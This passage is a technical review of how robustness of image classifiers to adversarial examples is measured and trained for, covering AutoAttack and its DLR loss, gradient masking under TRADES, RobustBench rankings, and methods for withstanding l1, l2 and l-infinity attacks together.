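4. After halving, go back to the image with the highest loss so far.

APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. The average gain was small, since the best single PGD setting left an average accuracy of 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

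### How large logits hide the gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, p_y is its probability, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every p_i is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish.

A network can reach this state without becoming more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 10 or 100 doesn't change any predicted label, so every adversarial example still works. The table shows the effect on three logits, with the correct class first.

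| Logits | Probabilities of the wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Best wrong logit minus correct logit | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.11 and 0.04 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.67 |
| 400, 200, 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ and 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.67 |

In the second row, p_y differs from 1 by two parts in a billion. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use can't represent a value this close to 1, so p_y is rounded to 1 and p_y − 1 becomes exactly zero. The gradient then loses the term that lowers the correct logit and keeps only the terms that raise the wrong ones. In the third row, the other two probabilities also round to zero, because the smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD stays at its current point.

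Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. Without that rescaling, even APGD on the cross-entropy loss left the network with 79.67% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

Their new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

DLR = −(correct logit − best wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

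For the logits in the table, the DLR loss is −2/3 at every scale because the scaling factor cancels. It is positive only if the network misclassifies the image. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the plain difference between two logits, which also avoids the vanishing probabilities, but its size still depends on the scale. On some networks, attacking with this difference left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacking with DLR did, and it never left accuracy more than 5 points lower.

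### The four attacks

AutoAttack combines the following attacks:

- **APGD on the cross-entropy**, with one run of 100 steps. It was the strongest of the attacks on defences that add randomness, provided that it averaged 20 gradients at each step. On ordinary networks it can fail badly: one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against it and 0.00% against the next attack.
- **Targeted APGD on the DLR loss**, with 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. It finds adversarial examples that large logits hide from the cross-entropy. Aiming at each class separately also helps, and lowered accuracy by up to 12.5 points more than untargeted DLR with five restarts.
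- **FAB**, short for fast adaptive boundary, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It repeatedly treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. Because it uses the gradients of the logits, vanishing probabilities do not stop it. On one CIFAR-10 network it left 29.10% accuracy, compared with 69.62% for APGD on the cross-entropy.
- **Square Attack**, a random search with 5,000 queries that changes square patches of the image. It reads the network's scores but no gradients, so it can succeed where the gradients mislead the other three.

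K-Winner Takes All, the defence with discontinuous units, shows why the set needs different kinds of attack. FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. Targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%. The original paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

### What AutoAttack did to published scores

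Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Adversarially trained networks held up much better than most other defences. The table gives l-infinity results, with a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

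| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Madry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 93.60% | 93.58% | 94.62% | 92.97% | 92.81% | 95.60% |

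Both CIFAR-10 networks lost about three points of accuracy, so TRADES kept its nine-point lead. Its old score came from PGD with 1,000 steps. Adapting the step size lowered that score by about one point, and the targeted DLR attack lowered it by another two.

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was clearly weaker than the gradient attacks on both networks, as expected if the networks' gradients are useful. On MNIST, it was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine networks tested, including Madry and TRADES. The gap was only two points for the Madry network, so PGD had also missed some l-infinity examples, but far fewer than in l2.

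One-step training also did better than its earlier results suggested. *Fast is better than free* used one-step attacks to train a CIFAR-10 network that kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than one percentage point below the Madry network. One-step training can therefore give real robustness if it avoids catastrophic overfitting.

For one MNIST network, a verifier had already proved that robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images.

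Scores changed less under l2 attacks. On five CIFAR-10 networks trained for l2 robustness, with a budget of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by 0.09 to 3.92 points, and the choice of loss made little difference.

### Retraining with tuned settings

AutoAttack compares finished networks, which their designers had trained with different settings. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed the settings of more than twenty methods in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size ranged from 32 to 256, and weight decay varied by a factor of five. Some researchers kept the network from the end of training, while others stopped early, before its robustness on new images began to fall.

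They then trained the same wide ResNet with PGD examples and with TRADES, under the same l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| PGD | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| PGD | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50% | 54.60% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04% | 57.41% | 53.83% |

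Weight decay hardly affected clean accuracy, so someone tuning a network on clean images would not notice its effect on robustness. With equal settings, TRADES led Madry training by about two points instead of nine. Most of its apparent advantage in 2020 therefore came from how the two published networks were trained, including the early stopping that TRADES used and Madry training did not. With the original TRADES perturbation budget of 0.031 and one further change of settings, Pang and colleagues raised the method's accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.64%.

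They also found that cutting the training attack short raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56%. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points under PGD but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the loss of robustness.

### When TRADES masks its gradients

In these experiments, PGD with 10 steps gave scores about three to five points higher than AutoAttack did. The gap can be much larger after TRADES training, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. (They are not the Li and colleagues who designed the S-O attack.) They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed. The table shows two of these networks under an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

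| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher accuracy both on clean images and under PGD, so a researcher who chose between the two networks by PGD accuracy would pick the one that is half as robust. Square Attack is far stronger than the gradient attacks on this network, which is clear evidence of gradient masking. The network's true robust accuracy may be even lower than measured, because most of the drop comes from Square Attack, a random search that stops after 5,000 queries.

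Li, Liang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-100 networks at a learning rate of 0.1 for each combination of batch size and β, the weight of the TRADES penalty. They called a training run unstable if the network's accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 unstable | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
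| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem for β = 3 but not for β = 1. The number of classes also seems to matter. With β = 3 and batches of 256, none of the six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable, but seven of ten CIFAR-100 runs and all three Tiny ImageNet runs were. The published CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues, trained with β = 6, lost about three points under AutoAttack, which gives no sign of the problem.

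When masking began, the networks sometimes became more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones, as also happens in one-step training. The gradient of the TRADES penalty with respect to the weights also jumped, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. Li, Liang and colleagues conclude that the network overfits to the training attack. The TRADES penalty stays low when the attack fails to change the network's prediction, whether because the network is robust or because its loss surface is too jagged for the attack to succeed.

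Accuracy under PGD barely changes when this happens, so they monitored the quality of the attack instead. Their measure, from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, is the further rise in loss that the final slope would allow. In l-infinity it equals

ε · Σ|gᵢ| − δᵀg

where g is the gradient at the end of the attack and δ is the change to the image. For example, take two pixels, a budget of 0.3 and a final gradient of (3, −4). If the attack ended at δ = (0.3, −0.3), the value is 2.1 − 2.1 = 0, the best possible. If it ended at (0.3, 0.1), the value is 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6, so the attack stopped well short of what the slope promised.

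Li, Liang and colleagues based their remedy on runs that recovered on their own. In these runs, one unusually large update briefly lowered clean accuracy and then returned the network to a smoother part of the loss surface. To provoke such updates, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch if the measure exceeded a threshold in the previous one. They never select a network from an epoch above the threshold. With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, the average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack fell from 14.7 points to 4.5, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, compared with an average of 20.1% for regular runs.

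### PGD scores in 2026

A change in robustness measured with PGD can still have the wrong sign. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) add to adversarial training a penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights. These correlations are the "second-order statistics" in the method's full name. They are unrelated to the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image, so S2O is not specifically a defence against second-order attacks.

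| CIFAR-10 training, l-infinity budget 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 52.77% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-18, PGD training + S2O (weight 0.05) | 53.82% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-18, PGD training + S2O (weight 0.1) | 55.11% | 48.3% |
| ResNet-18, PGD training + S2O (weight 0.3) | 54.24% | 46.5% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 56.82% | 52.7% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES + S2O | 58.34% | 54.1% |
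| Wide ResNet, TRADES + AWP | 59.67% | 56.2% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES + AWP + S2O | 61.12% | 55.9% |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also attacks the weights during training. Adding S2O to TRADES alone improved accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. Adding it to TRADES with AWP raised accuracy under PGD by 1.45 points but lowered it slightly under AutoAttack. Adding S2O with a weight of 0.3 to PGD training also raised accuracy under PGD and lowered it under AutoAttack. Jin and colleagues mention one exception to the improvements in the TRADES experiments. The differences under AutoAttack are small and repeated runs could reverse them, but PGD clearly exaggerates the benefit of S2O.

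In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tracked the whole path of PGD attacks, not just their results, on small Fashion-MNIST networks. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, with l-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At each of 20 steps, he recorded the loss, the angle between successive gradients, and whether the network still classified the image correctly.

| Network | Clean | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
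|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss rose along similar curves for the two adversarially trained networks and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the networks' accuracies differ by 60 points. But that difference appears at a budget of 0.2, and he recorded the curves at 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. One would expect similar curves from networks that are about equally robust at the budget tested.

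Durgule's result on gradient directions is more informative. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although the network trained at 0.2 was slightly more accurate under attack. Li, Liang and colleagues treat poorly aligned gradients as a sign of masking. Either that sign is unreliable, or the network trained at 0.2 masks its gradients and its PGD accuracy overstates its robustness. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, which could have helped settle the question.

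### RobustBench

Since 2021, the public leaderboard *RobustBench* has ranked defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate rankings for l2 and l-infinity. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes an older copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table. In that copy, the top two networks scored 71.07% and 70.69%, and both had trained on 50 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. The second was a WideResNet-70-16, and a network of the same design trained without synthetic images scored 57.20% in a comparison by Jin and colleagues. Extra data therefore probably contributed more to this progress than the choice between Madry training and TRADES.

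By June 2026 that WideResNet-70-16 had dropped to fifth place, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A larger network, the WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, was first on CIFAR-10. For l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a model by Amini and colleagues as the leader in July 2026. It also reports that robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in its l-infinity comparison classify 82% to 94% of clean images correctly, while the median for the ten best ordinary models is 99.44%.

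### Where AutoAttack overrates a model

An AutoAttack score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the 2020 tests, AutoAttack failed to match or lower the reported accuracy of only one network. Its score there was just 0.03 points higher than the earlier figure, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts. Because other gaps are more serious, *RobustBench* flags evaluations that may be unreliable and accepts results from adaptive attacks, which target the weaknesses of one defence. It lists the best known estimate of each defence's robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

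Losses based on the difference between two logits have a known weakness. If one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, the attack mostly follows the larger one, even where changing the other logit would work better. The Margin Decomposition attack addresses this imbalance. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that it was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, though this count does not show how large the differences were. Researchers have also claimed that a Hessian-based attack beats AutoAttack. SOAR, a defence designed around curvature, collapsed under AutoAttack.

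Three of the four attacks also need correct gradients from the defence, and AutoAttack can't correct faulty ones that the evaluator supplies. Diffusion purification defences use a generative model to clean each image before classifying it, and this step is random and hard to differentiate. Talluri describes later work in which their robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

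Gradients can vanish even in networks that nobody designed as a defence, such as the ballot-reading networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. On the simplest convolutional network, the gradient at PGD's first step was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles tested. On a ResNet-20, it was exactly zero for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles. APGD also failed on such networks, and some of them appeared robust even when the attacker could change the image without limit.

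The DLR loss, which should solve this problem, does not work with two classes because there is no third-highest logit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* therefore replaced it with a version close to the Carlini-Wagner loss. The study doesn't show that the full AutoAttack would fail, since FAB and Square Attack do not depend on the vanishing probabilities. The diagnostic that Li, Liang and colleagues use for TRADES would miss the problem, because it is zero when g is zero and also zero for a perfect attack.

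AutoAttack also tests only one norm at a time. The Madry MNIST network's 88.50% measures its accuracy under l-infinity attacks, not under the l2 attacks that defeat it. All six of the l2-trained networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 were for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so their experiments did not cover l2 attacks on MNIST, where PGD had failed most badly. Later benchmarks combine several norms.

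## Training for l2 and l-infinity at once, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who can choose between an l2 and an l-infinity budget needs only one of the two attacks to succeed. The relevant measure is therefore joint robust accuracy, which many papers call union accuracy. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm considered. As in the 2019 comparison, the lowest accuracy under any single norm is only an upper bound on joint accuracy, because different attacks can fool the network on different images.

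### A case where the norms must conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do well against attacks in both norms on a simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1. The weak features predict the class well only when added together.

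When d = 100, η = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.95, one classifier could use only the strong feature, and another could use only the sum of the weak features, which has mean 30y and standard deviation 10.

| Classifier | Clean | l-infinity 0.6 | l2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 84% |

The l-infinity attacker can shift each of the 100 weak features by 0.6, moving their sum from 30 to −30, but it can't reverse the strong feature. The l2 attacker can use its whole budget on the strong feature and change it from +1 to −1.

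The proof applies to any combination of features. Subtracting 2η = 0.6 from every weak feature of a class +1 input makes those features look like class −1, while the strong feature still points to class +1. Reversing the strong feature of a class −1 input produces exactly the same distribution. Any label a classifier gives is therefore right for one and wrong for the other, and its accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 100%. Under the strongest attacks within the budgets, they add up to at most 100%, so joint accuracy can't exceed 50%. A classifier that always answers "+1" also achieves 50%.

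Tramèr and Boneh state the theorem for l-infinity and l1 (the sum of the absolute changes). Reversing the strong feature changes one number by 2. This change has size 2 in both l1 and l2, so the bound also holds for an l2 budget of 2.

But the conflict depends on the budgets. With an l2 budget of 0.9, the attacker couldn't reverse the strong feature, and the first classifier would keep 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The theorem makes a trade-off on images plausible, but experiments are needed to measure how large that trade-off is.

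### Worst attack, average attack or alternation

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train a classifier against attacks in several norms. Both attack every training image separately in each norm. The "max" scheme then trains only on the attacked version with the highest loss, and the "avg" scheme trains on all of them.

Suppose the l-infinity attack raises the loss on an image to 0.4 and the l2 attack raises it to 1.9. The max scheme trains to lower the 1.9, while the avg scheme trains to lower the mean, 1.15. A third option is to use one norm at a time, either by alternating between them or by picking one at random for each batch. Li and colleagues alternated in their mixed training. Both methods also lower the mean over many updates, and they need only one attack per image, but half their updates use the weaker attack. Of these schemes, only max trains against an attacker who picks the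 more damaging norm for each image.

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh limited perturbations to 0.3 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 10 in l1. They ran several attacks per norm, including decision-based ones, on 1,000 test images.

| MNIST training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| l2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
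| l1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

Both schemes are far better than training on one norm. But the max scheme's joint accuracy is still 19 points below the 71.8% that a single network would reach if it matched the best specialist in each norm and the same images were hard in all of them.

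Gradient masking accounts for part of the shortfall. Against l2 attacks, the max network kept 75.7% accuracy under PGD but only 59.7% under the decision-based Boundary Attack. The network had learned threshold filters that resist the l-infinity attack, and these filters prevented the gradient attacks used in training from finding l2 and l1 adversarial examples. The training loss in those norms was therefore low even though such examples existed.

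This is a clearer case of a degenerate minimum in multi-step training than the mixed Madry network of Li and colleagues, because Tramèr and Boneh inspected the filters and confirmed the masking with gradient-free attacks. Oddly, training on l2 examples alone avoids the problem, even though threshold filters would have lowered the training loss there too, since the l-infinity-trained network resists l2 PGD better than the l2-trained one does. The l2-trained network has a higher training loss than it would with threshold filters, but much more real robustness. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several norms, but both take a lot of computation.

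Their CIFAR-10 experiment covers l-infinity and l1 but not l2, with budgets of 4/255 and 2000/255 (about 7.8).

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Here the max scheme came within about five points of the 66.2% ideal, with no sign of the gradient masking seen on MNIST. Joint accuracy was close to the accuracy in each norm, so most images were robust to both attacks or to neither. Both multi-norm networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, which suggests that they memorised some images instead of learning features that are robust in both norms.

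Joint accuracy covers only attacks that use one norm at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also tried splitting the attack budget between norms, for example by using half of the l-infinity budget and half of the l1 budget. This doesn't help the attacker against a linear classifier, but it lowered the max-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### The argument from high-dimensional geometry

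In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019), Araujo, Meunier and colleagues gave a more general reason to expect conflict, which they developed in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020). They compared an l-infinity cube with an l2 ball of the same volume. The two shapes mostly overlap in two dimensions, but the fraction of volume they share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows.

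For CIFAR-10, they used an l-infinity budget of 0.031 and an l2 budget of 0.83, which give roughly equal volumes. A random point in the cube almost always has an l2 distance of about 0.99 from the image, so it lies outside the ball. A random point in the ball typically has around 120 of its 3,072 values beyond the l-infinity limit, so it lies outside the cube. The formula in the 2020 paper limits the overlap to about one part in 2,000 for MNIST and one part in 10¹³ for CIFAR-10. (The paper's table lists far smaller fractions, which don't follow from the formula.)

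Araujo and colleagues conclude that a perfect l-infinity defence would have practically no chance of stopping an l2 attack if adversarial examples were uniformly distributed in the space. Their argument depends largely on that assumption, but a classifier's decision boundary isn't scattered at random, and protecting the l2 or l-infinity ball around an input can also push the boundary away from the other ball.

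For a linear classifier, the l2 robustness that follows from l-infinity robustness depends more on the learned weights than on how much the l2 ball and the l-infinity cube overlap in volume. An l-infinity attack can shift the output by up to the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and an l2 attack by up to the budget times the weights' Euclidean length. If the 3,072 weights come from a normal distribution and the classifier withstands every l-infinity change of up to 0.031, it also withstands every l2 change of up to about 1.37. This covers the whole l2 ball of radius 0.83, even though the ball and the cube share almost no volume. If only one weight were nonzero, the guaranteed l2 distance would be only 0.031.

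Araujo and colleagues measured the perturbations from l2 and l-infinity PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks in both norms. None of the l2 PGD examples lay inside the l-infinity cube, even on an undefended network. The largest change to a single input value averaged 0.075 on that network and 0.200 on an l-infinity-trained one, so l-infinity training had pushed the attack towards larger changes in fewer values. The l-infinity PGD perturbations had an average l2 length of 1.40 on the undefended network and 1.64 on an l2-trained one, close to the 1.72 at the cube's corners.

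The accuracies fit the geometric argument less well. The l-infinity-trained network had 43% accuracy under l-infinity PGD and 37% under l2 PGD, while the l2-trained network had 37% under l-infinity PGD and 52% under l2 PGD. An undefended network had 0% under both. Training in one norm therefore gave substantial protection in the other, at least against 20-step PGD, even though the two attacks ended at different points.

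The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest l2 change that succeeds, instead of using the full change allowed. On the undefended network, 70% of its examples lay inside both the l2 ball and the l-infinity cube. After l-infinity training, 29% lay inside both, and 71% lay inside the ball but outside the cube. Networks with plain adversarial training, in one norm or both, had 0% accuracy under the attack, while those that also added random noise to the input kept 30% to 41%. The 0% figure is hard to interpret because the 2019 paper states a size limit only for "bounded attacks", and an attack without a limit can defeat any classifier. The 2020 paper omits the Carlini-Wagner accuracies.

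Both papers also compare methods of mixed training on l2 and l-infinity. Choosing between the two norms at random gave 40% accuracy under l-infinity PGD and 55% under l2 PGD, slightly better than the 37% and 50% from always choosing the more damaging example. However, the lower of the two scores for random choice was only three points above the lower score of either single-norm network. Neither paper reports joint accuracy.

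### Fine-tuning a robust network

Multi-norm training takes a lot of computation because it runs two or three attacks on every image. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) reduced this by starting from a network that was already robust in one norm and training it for only three more epochs on CIFAR-10. They also left out l2 examples, based on a geometric argument that leads to the opposite conclusion from the volume argument.

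A linear classifier that is safe in an l1 region and an l-infinity region is also safe in their convex hull, which contains every line segment joining a point in one region to a point in the other. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in l1 and 8/255 in l-infinity, the largest l2 ball inside the union of the two regions has a radius of 0.22, while the largest inside the hull has a radius of about 0.6, which covers the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

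To test whether this holds for deep networks, Croce and Hein trained them with several pairs of l1 and l-infinity budgets. The hull's radius was the same for every pair, while the radius for the two regions alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks' l2 robustness was similar for all pairs, as expected from the hull's constant radius.

Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) attacks each batch in either l1 or l-infinity, more often choosing the norm in which the network currently makes more errors. An epoch took 160 seconds, compared with 466 for the max scheme. The next table shows the effect of E-AT on a very large network, a WideResNet-70-16, and includes networks fine-tuned on a single new norm. Joint accuracy covers attacks of size 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1.

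| Original training | Fine-tuning | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | none | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| l-infinity | l2 | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% | not reported |
| l-infinity | E-AT | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| l2 | none | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| l2 | l-infinity | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% | not reported |
| l2 | E-AT | 51.9% | 79.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% |

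Three epochs of fine-tuning raised joint accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, but almost all of that gain came from better accuracy under l1 attacks. The original l-infinity network was already 66.9% accurate under l2 attacks. Fine-tuning it on l2 raised that figure by 13 points but lowered its accuracy under l-infinity attacks by 18. An attacker limited to l2 and l-infinity might therefore succeed more often against the fine-tuned network than against the original.

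### RAMP and its successors

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tried to stop a network from losing its first kind of robustness while it learns a second. Their method attacks each image in the two norms whose regions have the largest volumes, and adds two terms:

max-scheme loss + λ · KL( p_q ‖ p_r )

Here p_q and p_r are the network's predictions for the same image under attacks q and r. The second term applies only to images that the network still classifies correctly under attack q, and it pulls p_r towards p_q. This restriction avoids the objection that the TRADES penalty can pull predictions towards a wrong class.

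RAMP also trains on clean images. After each epoch, it compares the weight changes from clean and adversarial training layer by layer. If the two changes point in opposing directions in a layer, RAMP discards the clean one. Otherwise, it scales the clean change by their cosine similarity and averages the result with the adversarial change.

The next table compares methods on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, again with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. MSD, from 2019, computes a step in each norm at every PGD iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The RAMP figures come from Jiang and Singh, and the others from Croce and Hein.

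| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Random norm for each batch | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
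| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

Random choice and the avg scheme give nearly the same results, as expected, since they share an objective. The max scheme gains about four points in joint accuracy but loses about four on clean images. RAMP leads the max scheme by 0.6 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs.

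The max network's accuracy is within three points of the specialist's in both l-infinity and l2. Its joint accuracy for those two norms must lie between 44.0%, its joint accuracy for all three norms, and 45.7%, its l-infinity accuracy. So one CIFAR-10 network can withstand both budgets about as well as it withstands the l-infinity budget alone. It is unclear whether this improves on plain l-infinity training, because the l-infinity-trained network's joint accuracy for the two norms could be anywhere from 24% to 48%.

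The conflict is sharper with a larger l2 budget. When Jiang and Singh raised it to 1.5 and kept the others unchanged, l2 attacks became the hardest to withstand. RAMP's robust accuracy was 43.4% against l-infinity attacks, 37.2% against l2 attacks and 37.1% jointly, while its clean accuracy fell to 74.4%. The max scheme reached 35.6% jointly and E-AT 25.5%. E-AT's low result is unsurprising because it leaves out l2 examples, a choice justified for a radius of 0.6, far below 1.5.

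RAMP's advantage is larger when it fine-tunes bigger networks. On the WideResNet-70-16, it reached 53.3% joint accuracy and E-AT reached 51.6%. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 255 in l1, RAMP reached 29.1% with a small vision transformer and E-AT reached 23.4%. But Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% for E-AT with the same type of transformer, so differences in training or testing may explain part of that gap.

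Jin and colleagues later added their S2O penalty to RAMP's framework and report the best joint accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, one of which uses the l2 limit of 1.5. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, in which a router determines how to use several specialised subnetworks for each image. It reports 18.23% joint accuracy over l1, l2 and l-infinity on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%.

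Papers don't always use "union" to mean joint accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of the l-infinity and l2 scores under AutoAttack. By that definition, the l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 above would have a union score of about 54%, although its joint accuracy can't exceed 48.1%.

### Average and worst-case robustness in MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three of the types were l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, and the others included colour changes, small shifts of pixels and elastic distortions.

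A defence's score under each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. For example, a defence with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the ResNet-18 has 60%. The highest average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76, for a network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity examples with extra data. A TRADES network trained only on l2 examples, also with extra data, came second with 65.44, so training on three norms brought little advantage by this measure.

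The best worst-case score was 3.30. Even if the specialist kept 90% accuracy under the same attack, a defence with that score would keep about 3%, less than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The networks with the highest worst-case scores had some of the lowest clean accuracies, about 72%.

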